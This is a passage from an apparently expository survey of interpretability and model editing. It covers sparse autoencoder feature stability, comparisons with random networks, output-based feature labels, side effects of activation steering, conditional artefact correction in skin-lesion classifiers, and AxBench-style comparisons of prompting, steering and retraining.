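A dictionary also depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, in the same order, changing only the random numbers that training started from. They then paired up the features to make the two dictionaries match as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the feature and between the directions that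 rebuild the activations.

In Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 features were shared between runs. In Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of the unmatched features still had accurate labels. One responded to definite articles and other common words in formal legal language, and a model using its label scored 0.91 out of 1 at telling passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short linking words. An expert who fails to find a concept in one dictionary can't conclude that the network lacks it, because another run might have produced a feature for it.

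The proportion of features that are shared depends heavily on the choice of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older design (ReLU) that penalises total activity instead of fixing how many features can be active. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older design is more stable and that longer training also improves stability. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

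That is enough for some kinds of steering. A street map and a postcode map divide a city differently, but someone can find a house with either. In practice, though, an expert's edits apply only to the dictionary they were made in, and if someone retrains the autoencoder, the features the expert chose may no longer exist.

### Comparisons with random networks

The features of a network that has learnt nothing should not correspond to learnt concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it. It was then given passages with certain words marked and judged, from the description, whether the marks showed where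 the feature was active.

In many cases, the random networks' descriptions scored about as well as the trained networks'. A control showed that the test itself worked. When the researchers gave a trained network random numbers in place of each word, with new numbers every time the word occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

A random network can get good scores because it responds to the same word in much the same way each time. Its activations for "ruler" differ from those for "mole", so an autoencoder can find a feature for each. The label "the word ruler" may be accurate even though the network has not learnt what a ruler is. A high score can therefore show that a label fits a feature without showing that the network learnt the feature.

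Other evidence separates trained networks from random ones more clearly. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but not in the random ones, as one would expect if the trained models' later features represented more abstract concepts. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. In a study of chess games, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

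A related test keeps the trained network but makes part of the autoencoder random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal autoencoders on language models with three restricted baselines. The first used fixed random values for the directions that rebuild the activations. The second let those directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The third fixed the directions that determine when each feature is active.

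| Measure | Random baselines | Normal autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels fit | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The baselines are only partly random. In the version with limited movement, a direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When only the rebuilding directions are fixed, training can still change when each feature is active, which is what the label describes. The baselines may do well because the parts that were free to change learnt something useful.

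Even so, the similar scores mean that these measures can't show whether an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this more directly using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. If real models are similar, autoencoders are most likely to miss rare concepts, which include many of the cues an expert wants to correct.

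The best reply to these results may be that sparse features are still useful in practice. In SHIFT, researchers used them to remove a gender cue that they could not remove by interpreting neurons. An edit like that can work even if the features are not the model's own or differ between runs, but only if they respond to what the expert thinks they respond to.

### Rebuilding a layer from its descriptions

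If descriptions captured what features do, a program could use them to replace part of a network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M. They first trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to compute a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time, and each feature got a one-sentence description.

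They then gave Llama 3 8B a passage and a feature's description, and asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how active the feature should be on the last word. Repeating this for every feature and 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions. They replaced Pythia's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much worse Pythia became at predicting the next word.

With the transcoder alone in place, Pythia was only as good as a version of itself trained on 25% of the data. When every activation was predicted from a description, it was only as good as a version trained on 10% to 15%, which was hardly better than setting the layer's output to zero. Using a sparse autoencoder instead of the transcoder gave similar results.

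The cause is again the base-rate problem, on a larger scale. When a feature was inactive, Llama correctly predicted this about 80% of the time. With over 32,000 inactive features, the other 20% would produce about 6,500 false activations alongside the 32 real ones. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would leave about 320 false activations. Llama would need about 99.9% accuracy to keep them from outnumbering the real ones.

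Paulo and Belrose reduced the problem by rescaling each feature's predictions so that the feature was predicted to be active about as often as it really was. This removed many wrong activations, but also some correct ones. Without the rescaling, replacing even 20% of the features ruined the model's performance.

The rescaling was imperfect because 10,000 passages contain few examples of a rare feature being active. When the researchers matched the predictions to the features' real activity on the same passages, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero. They expect that 100,000 passages would give a similar improvement without this matching, but that experiment was too expensive to run. A stronger model than Llama 3 8B might also make better predictions from the same descriptions.

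An expert who wants to switch off one feature needs only that feature's label to be right, not this level of accuracy across a whole layer. But the same arithmetic applies to a single feature. On average, a feature is active on about one word in a thousand. If its label correctly excludes about 80% of the words where the feature is inactive and catches every real activation, only about one in 200 of the words that fit the label will activate the feature, so switching it off would leave the other 199 unchanged.

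## Does changing a detector have only the effect its label suggests?

A label can describe perfectly what activates a unit without describing what changing the unit would do. What activates the unit depends on the weights leading into it, but its effect depends on the weights leading out. For example, a detector might respond to every ruler and nothing else, yet later layers might use its output to estimate the lesion's size, or might not use it at all.

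Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a language model feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition. Strengthening it makes the model more likely to write about war. These findings are consistent, because the feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Still, someone who found this feature by searching for "business" and strengthened it would probably be surprised by the result.

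### Describing a feature by its output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to describe a feature by its effect. One of them, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the model's readout weights to score every word in the vocabulary. For the "plain language" direction in the leaflet example, "fever" would rank above "pyrexia". A language model then writes a description based on the highest- and lowest-ranked words.

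TokenChange sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and records which words' scores change most. This takes the later layers into account, which VocabProj skips. Both methods need much less computation than searching a large collection of text for passages that activate the feature.

The researchers compared these descriptions with the usual kind, which a language model writes from the passages that activate a feature most. In one test, they checked whether sentences written to fit a description activated the feature more than unrelated sentences did. In the other, they strengthened the feature while the model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a second language model which of the three sets of text matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

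Descriptions based on activating passages generally did better on the first test and worse on the second, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. The best descriptions combined both kinds of evidence and, on Gemma 2, beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. For another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one, and for 13% the two had no clear relation. Mismatches may be more common in a whole library, because the researchers only compared descriptions that had passed their tests.

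Output descriptions can also label features that seem never to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 of these "dead" features, based on the words each one promoted. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's running total of activations, but only 9% of those from its MLP layers, which add to that total. An expert's search may therefore miss a usable feature because nobody has found text that activates it.

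### Choosing features that affect the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature two scores. Both use the 20 words that the feature's direction promotes most, found as in VocabProj. The input score is the proportion of the feature's most activating words that appear in this list. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to write a word from the list after a strong push along the feature's direction. If the push raises one word's probability from almost 0 to 0.8, making it the most likely next word, the output score is about 0.8.

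Few features in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. One early feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Strengthening it slightly had no visible effect, but strengthening it a lot made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature represented the word the model had just read, so strengthening it produced what usually follows that word.

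A later feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Someone searching through activating passages would have had little reason to label this feature "hair".

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score helps choose features for steering. They used 1,000 concept-feature pairs from AxBench, in which a language model rates the steered text for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

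| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31, compared with the paper's own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement that the paper reports is relative to AxBench's older figures. All of these gains overstate the benefit to an expert, because the average leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter. An expert who needs one of those concepts still has to find another feature.

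Steering with several features at once doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, for every selection method tested, adding more top-ranked features eventually stopped improving the results. Beyond that point, features with little effect or the wrong effect outweighed the useful ones.

### Why other answers change too

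Even a well-chosen feature usually affects more than its target. If a program moves the activations h by an amount a along a direction d, any score that the model computes with weights v changes from v · h to

v · (h + a·d) = v · h + a(v · d)

The score stays the same only if v · d is zero, which means that v and d are at right angles.

Suppose a photograph of a skin lesion contains two units of the "ruler" direction d = (0.6, 0.8), and a program removes them, so a = −2. The classifier has four possible answers.

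| Answer | Readout weights v | v · d | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Mole | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Angioma | (−0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Keratosis | (0.5, −1.0) | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The expert wanted to stop the ruler from counting towards melanoma. The edit does that, but it also raises keratosis by two points relative to angioma, which may or may not be right.

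If rulers tend to appear beside a certain kind of lesion, training is likely to produce overlapping directions for the two. Random directions would cause little trouble in a large network. In a layer with 512 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so with v of length 1, a push of 5 would change the score by only about 0.2.

A program could protect one answer by subtracting from d the part that lies along v. This protection is exact at the readout but not in earlier layers, because later computations can mix the directions again. The subtraction also changes the edit's effect on the cue.

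### Measured side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, chosen because they seemed related to social bias or political views. One was active in discussions of gender bias. Increasing its strength from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, even though the feature was not particularly active in text about age.

Another feature, labelled as an anti-abortion stance, increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. By contrast, two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested. Because Anthropic estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, the smaller differences may be noise.

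Side effects can also reach abilities with no obvious link to the feature. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes strengthening a small model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The model then refused more safe requests too, and it did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning even though it refused none of the questions in them.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects more systematically. They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and detecting harmful intent, and computed a steering direction for each behaviour in each of three language models. They then steered with every direction that worked and had another model rate the output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

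Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007. Most of the variation was in whether the model became more elaborate or more terse. A paediatrician who asks for plainer leaflets might therefore also get shorter explanations.

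Some pairs of behaviours had side effects on each other that went in opposite directions. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

The formula a(v · d) allows two behaviours to affect each other differently because the direction that changes a behaviour need not be the one that measures it. Suppose behaviour A has a steering direction of (1, 0) and is measured with weights of (1, −0.5), while behaviour B has a steering direction of (0, 1) and is measured with weights of (0.5, 1). A push of 1 towards A raises B by 0.5, but the same push towards B lowers A by 0.5. The two steering directions are at right angles, so someone comparing only those directions would expect no interaction.

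In line with this, the similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by adding a matrix W, fitted to ordinary unsteered text, that predicts how a change in one layer carries over to a later one. If r is the direction that measures a behaviour in the later layer, the predicted side effect is proportional to

r · Wd

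Among the 10% of side effects with the largest predicted values, the formula got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The formula can help decide what to test before using an edit, but it is too unreliable to replace testing.

Stronger edits generally have larger side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two versions of Gemma 2 and found that methods with adjustable strength usually did more damage elsewhere as they became more effective. Some weak edits improved unrelated scores, but reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains. This fits the formula, since a(v · d) changes sign when a does.

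The side effects found also depend on the test inputs. Yang and colleagues developed the edits in English and tested them in four other languages on the smaller model. The intended effect usually remained, but for 11 of 13 methods the answers lost more relevance to the question than they had in English. The loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale when the steering direction was a simple difference of averages, while the intended effect hardly changed.

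### Correcting only when the cue is present

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, studied the same problem in image classifiers. They started from an existing method that sets the amount of an artefact's direction in each image to the average for clean images. Like the probe edits of Laguna and colleagues, this method makes the smallest change that reaches its target value, but the target is that average instead of the expert's value.

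If clean photographs average 0.5 along the "reflection" direction, the method moves a photograph with a value of 2.0 to 0.5, as intended. But it also moves a clean photograph with a value of 0.9 to 0.5, so it is harmless only if all clean photographs have about the same value.

Changing a detector can have effects that its label doesn't suggest. On ISIC2019, a large collection of skin lesion photographs, clean images with pale skin or white patches had high values along the reflection direction. Removing that direction also removed information about those features.

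The researchers therefore corrected an image only if a detector found the artefact and the classifier had predicted a diagnosis associated with that artefact. They tested this on three networks, for reflections, band-aids and skin markers. In a separate test, they added reflections to every photograph.

| Network | Photographs | No correction | Always correct | Correct only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
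| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet18 | Reflections added | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | Reflections added | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflections added | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

Correcting every image did serious harm. It left EfficientNet-B0 with the same accuracy and F1 score as a classifier that gives every photograph the same diagnosis. The conditional version avoided nearly all of this harm on clean photographs but fixed much less of the original problem. On VGG16, it recovered only about seven points, compared with 37 for constant correction, probably because the conditions often failed to trigger. Relying on the predicted diagnosis alone worked better there, with 47.7% accuracy on the altered photographs and 78.2% on clean ones.

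Making the correction conditional can't fix a faulty direction either. The conditional correction lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 83.9% to 58.9% on real photographs that already contained one of the artefacts. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 56 such photographs, but the drop would still mean 14 more mistakes.

The method did better on artificial pictures of birds. The researchers put a green box in a third of the training pictures of one species and labelled those pictures as the other species. ResNet18 then correctly classified only 12.1% of test pictures with the box. Correcting every picture raised this to 100%, but only because the network now gave the same answer for everything, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. Correcting only the pictures in which a detector found the box gave an accuracy of 97.0% on pictures with the box and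 97.6% on those without it.

Requiring a detector to find the cue before applying a correction suits an instruction such as "ignore the ruler", which is irrelevant to photographs without a ruler. It doesn't help when the cue is misleading for one class and useful for another. For example, hurdles in the background may mislead a horse classifier, but suppressing them can also suppress the stripes that identify a zebra. Bareeva and colleagues suggest making the correction depend on the predicted class in such cases.

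### When other units carry the same information

An edit can also have too little effect. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 when a photograph contains a ruler, and a later unit computes the smaller of 1 and their sum. If an edit sets only one of the two units to 0, the later unit's output is still 1.

| Units left on | Sum | Later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
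| Second only | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When two units are redundant, switching off either one alone changes nothing, so testing units one at a time would make both look unimportant. An expert might see a correctly labelled ruler unit go to zero and still get the same diagnosis. The melanoma classifier that kept reacting to artefacts after losing 40 neurons may have had this kind of redundancy.

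Directions can have the same problem. EfficientNet-B0 also learnt the green-box rule, and classified only 6.1% of the pictures with a box correctly. After the researchers removed the box's direction from every picture, accuracy on the pictures with a box fell to 3.0%, although the network still classified 91.6% of clean pictures correctly. The network must still have been detecting the box some other way.

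A single direction rarely captures everything a cue changes. Bareeva and colleagues added artefacts to clean pictures and compared the resulting changes in ResNet18's activations with the artefact's direction. The average cosine was 0.82 for a green box and 0.62 for reflections. Removing the direction from a change with a cosine of 0.62 leaves about 78% of the change's length. Some of what remains may arise only because the added reflection covers part of the picture, but later layers can use the rest.

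Removing more directions increases the risk of harm. In a third experiment, the researchers removed directions for ten background objects from a classifier of ten bird species. ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93.3% to 3.6%, worse than guessing. Correcting only when needed kept accuracy at 93.3%.

### Why a strong push can break the model

An edit that is too weak to have an effect can be made stronger, but a large edit can produce activations that the later layers did not receive in training. Anthropic compares such states to ungrammatical sentences. In Claude 3 Sonnet, steering any of the 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

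Part of the damage may come from normalisation, which many language models use to rescale activations to a standard length before the next calculation. Suppose the activations have a length of 10, and a program adds a push at right angles to them.

| Size of push | Length before rescaling | Share of the original signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 11.2 | 89% |
| 10 | 14.1 | 71% |
| 50 | 51.0 | 20% |
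| 100 | 100.5 | 10% |

With a push of 100, the rescaled activations contain only a tenth of the original information about the sentence, and nearly all the rest is the added concept. This could explain why the "hair" feature produced a sensible sentence at moderate strength but made the model repeat "hair" over and over at high strength.

Even a small change to a detector can be abnormal. If every ruler in the training photographs also activated a detector for straight edges, raising only the ruler detector's activation would create a combination that never occurred in those photographs. Anthropic suggests multiplying features that are already active instead of adding a fixed amount, which would at least avoid introducing a concept where it doesn't belong. That could help an expert who wants to weaken a cue, but not one who wants the model to notice something it missed.

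### Labels made by intervention

Output descriptions for language models consist of words because those models produce words. An image feature doesn't promote words directly, but some models combine an image encoder with a language model that can describe what the encoder detects. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used the language model in two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, to label the image features.

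In one study, researchers gave the model a plain white image, added one feature's direction throughout the encoder's activations, and asked the language model to describe the image. They used the description as the feature's label. Kulkarni and colleagues had used a similar procedure to test existing labels. The new method doesn't need a collection of photographs, and larger language models gave better labels.

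For comparison, the researchers had the same models write labels from the five images that activated each feature most, with heat maps marking the active regions. They also tried combining the two methods by showing the model those five images while strengthening the feature. To score a label, they generated pictures that fitted it and checked whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did.

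| How the model made the label | AUROC, Gemma 3 | AUROC, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the feature on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Looking at the top five images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Labels from the white image were the least accurate, but they avoided the common mistake of including objects that only appear alongside what the feature detects. For example, a feature for branches may be most active in photographs of birds, so a model that is shown only those photographs may label it "bird perched on a branch". With the white image, which contains no bird, the model described that feature as a dense cluster of thin branches with berries.

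Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most. For over 40% of them in both models, the white-image method described background and the top-image method described an animal. Hiding everything outside the active region reduced this share to 6% to 8%, so showing the surroundings caused much of the problem. The mistake is presumably much rarer overall, because the researchers chose features on which the methods disagreed.

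This experiment didn't test whether labels made by changing a feature are better for steering, though it seems natural that they would be. Its scores all measure whether a label predicts which images activate the feature, not whether someone could use the label to choose a successful edit. The white-image labels' lower scores are therefore not evidence against using them to guide steering. For language models, output descriptions matched the steered text better, which is direct evidence in their favour.

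That evidence concerns adding a concept, while experts often want to remove one. Reversing an edit doesn't always reverse its effect, as the protein experiments showed, so a label based on turning a feature up may not describe what happens when a program switches it off. To remove a ruler, the expert needs to know that the feature is active when a ruler is present, and how the diagnosis changes without it. Input labels are better at describing the first. A test on a white image can't show the second, because there is no diagnosis to change.

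The white-image method also requires a language model that can read the encoder's output, which an ordinary skin classifier doesn't have. For such a classifier, a researcher could label the neurons from the images that activate them most, switch off the candidate ruler neurons on photographs with and without rulers, and record how every diagnosis changes. This may take more photographs than the expert hoped to collect, but it tests the actual edit.

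## When do prompting or retraining work better?

If a model accepts text and follows instructions, an expert should usually try a prompt first. On AxBench, the main benchmark for this comparison, prompts beat most methods that edit activations. If a model doesn't follow instructions, the expert can either edit the frozen network or retrain some of its weights. Retraining takes more resources, but it can fix faults that remain after an edit. If the network's activations don't contain the distinction the expert is making, training the representation may be the only remedy.

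### What each option needs

| | Prompting | Editing a detector or its readout weight | Retraining the readout | Retraining the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | None | Examples for finding and labelling detectors | The original training data | The original training data, often with new examples |
| Access | The input | Activations or readout weights | Activations and readout weights | All the weights |
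| Expert's time | Minutes to write and revise an instruction | Minutes to choose detectors, longer to check side effects | Minutes to describe a failure | Minutes for a description, much longer if new examples need labels |
| What it can change | How the model uses what it computes, while the prompt is present | Reliance on a concept that has a detector | How every existing activation counts towards the answer | What the network can detect |
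| How to check it | Outputs | Outputs and the edited value | Outputs and the new weights | Outputs, because old labels of units may no longer hold |

All four need test cases with and without the cue. An edit is the easiest to inspect, since anyone can see that the ruler's weight is zero. But the network may still use the ruler through other units.

### Prompting against steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Its 500 concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the methods that needed training learnt from 72 answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary answers that the Gemma model supplied for contrast. For prompting, a language model turned the concept's description into an instruction, which went in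 front of every request.

The steering test used ten ordinary requests per concept. Methods with an adjustable strength used five of them to choose the strength and the other five for the score. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the request (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

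Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A push that puts the concept into every sentence therefore scores zero if the output doesn't address the request.

The table averages the scores over the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | What it changes | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
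| LoReFT | Activations, by an edit trained on the example answers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Weights, by adding small trained matrices | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | Activations, along one direction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations, along one direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Activations, along one direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

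Prompting tied with LoReFT on the smaller Gemma 2 model but clearly beat it on the larger one, probably because larger models follow instructions better. If so, prompting's lead may be wider on today's models, which are far more capable than either.

Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits activations and leaves the model's own weights frozen, so the results don't show that editing activations is a poor method in itself. Edits trained on examples of the desired answers did well, while features chosen by their descriptions did badly. If an expert supplies only a phrase, the edit has to rely on feature descriptions unless a language model writes the examples, as one did here.

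The benchmark also tests detection, where a method has to tell text that contains a concept from text that doesn't. A method can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. Linear probes were very good at detection (average AUROC 0.940) but among the worst at steering. When the researchers used the labelled examples to pick the sparse feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve (0.157, compared with 0.165).

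Some of AxBench's conditions favoured prompting. The prompts were much longer than a typical expert's comment. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write prompts for the same benchmark and gives their average length as 93 tokens. Wu and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's labels for the sparse features often describe particular words and miss abstract ideas, which partly explains the features' low scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark's concepts as often too fine-grained and not organised by subject. AxBench also tests only adding a concept, not removing one.

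### Updates to the benchmark

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels make sparse features much more useful. Their labels were the topic tags, such as "baseball", that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each post, a program measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted the tag if that share exceeded a threshold. It then matched features with the tags they predicted best. People often don't tag topics they mention only in passing, so the scoring favoured features that were active through much of a post.

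With these labels, features from several of the 11 forums steered the 9B model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still did worse than prompts, which also improved with the simpler labels. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as before, so the gain did not come just from an easier test.

However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each forum. This shows that some features steer well, but the concept an expert wants may not be among them. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products. They also found that the language model rating the answers sometimes gave zero for a concept that was plainly present.

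*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that trains activation edits to mimic the effect of a prompt. It beat prompting on one layer of each Gemma model. The answers included the concept more reliably, although the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. Experts can also combine a prompt with activation steering. In separate tests, models given both followed instructions better than with the prompt alone, but some became less coherent.

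Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for LoRA on the 2B model, compared with 0.64 in the original study. The newer test used different requests and shorter answers, and covered several training settings for each concept.

### Where prompting isn't available

Ordinary image classifiers and protein models such as ESM-2 have no input for instructions. Some language models were never trained to follow instructions, so adding "ignore the person's gender" to a biography would only give them more text to process.

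CLIP is a partial exception, because an expert can rewrite the phrases it compares with a picture, such as "a waterbird" and "a landbird". The expert can mention the misleading cue, for example by describing each kind of bird on each kind of background, but this doesn't reliably make CLIP ignore the cue. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) collects results for such prompts on two versions of CLIP. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.6% to 55.9% for the smaller version but fell from 27.3% to 10.4% for the larger one. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, it fell for both versions.

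### Turning a description into training

Clarify instead uses an expert's phrase to change the classifier's training. The interface shows pictures of one class, separated into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP then sorts the pictures by their similarity to the phrase, and a score shows how well the phrase separates the mistakes from the correct answers. For example, if "red" doesn't pick out the red squares, the user can try "crimson".

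Once the user is satisfied, the program splits that class's training pictures into those that match the phrase and those that don't. It retrains the readout, with the rest of the network frozen, to minimise

max(average loss on matching pictures, average loss on the others)

Suppose 10% of the square pictures are red. One readout has a loss of 2.0 on red squares and 0.1 on the rest, and another has losses of 0.5 and 0.4. Ordinary training selects the first because its average loss is lower, at 0.29 against 0.41. Clarify selects the second because its loss on the worse group is 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the first.

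CLIP has to recognise the phrase well enough to sort the pictures. Training then determines which of the classifier's activations to use, so the method doesn't have to find a detector for "red" in the classifier.

In one study, 26 non-experts each spent an average of 2.7 minutes on a dataset. The table shows the results for classifiers built on a frozen CLIP image encoder.

| Training | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
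|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Classes balanced, no descriptions | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO, which needs group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The best descriptions worked about as well as background or gender labels for the pictures, and those labels take far longer to collect. On CelebA, though, much of the improvement came from balancing the classes, which doesn't require descriptions. On Waterbirds, the average participant raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points but lowered average accuracy by about 12.

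The figures for participants are also somewhat optimistic, because most people wrote several phrases and Lee and colleagues used the one that gave each person the highest worst-group accuracy. Nobody could identify that phrase without group labels. The phrases included obvious ones such as "forest" and "men", as well as "smiles" and "a lot of tree trunks".

The researchers then used the interface themselves on ImageNet and found 31 cues that marked difficult pictures. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed all those on cars. Retraining the readout raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the new readout still got most of the difficult pictures wrong.

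### How much removal achieves alone

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, measured the effects of removal and retraining separately. Six computer science students marked unwanted concepts in a post-hoc concept bottleneck and in PIP-Net, which learns its own visual concepts and shows them as patches of training pictures. After removing the marked concepts, the researchers retrained only the readout of the post-hoc model but all the weights of PIP-Net.

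Their retraining method, CBDebug, turns the students' choices into a weight for every training picture. If a student removes "beach", the program scores each picture for "beach". It then gives more weight to pictures that go against the usual pattern, such as a waterbird away from the beach. To calculate the weights, it shuffles the class labels, which breaks their link with the beach, and trains a small model to tell shuffled examples from real ones. If η is the estimated probability that an example comes from the shuffled set, its weight is

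u = η / (1 − η)

Take 100 training pictures, half of them waterbirds and half of them with a beach:

| | Real pictures | Expected after shuffling | η | Weight u | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, beach | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Waterbird, no beach | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird, beach | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird, no beach | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |

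After weighting, the beach no longer predicts the bird. The program also blends or pastes pictures of removed concepts into some of the low-weight pictures without changing their labels. For example, it might add bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

The results below are worst-group accuracies. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs when most training pictures of one animal are indoors and most of the other are outdoors.

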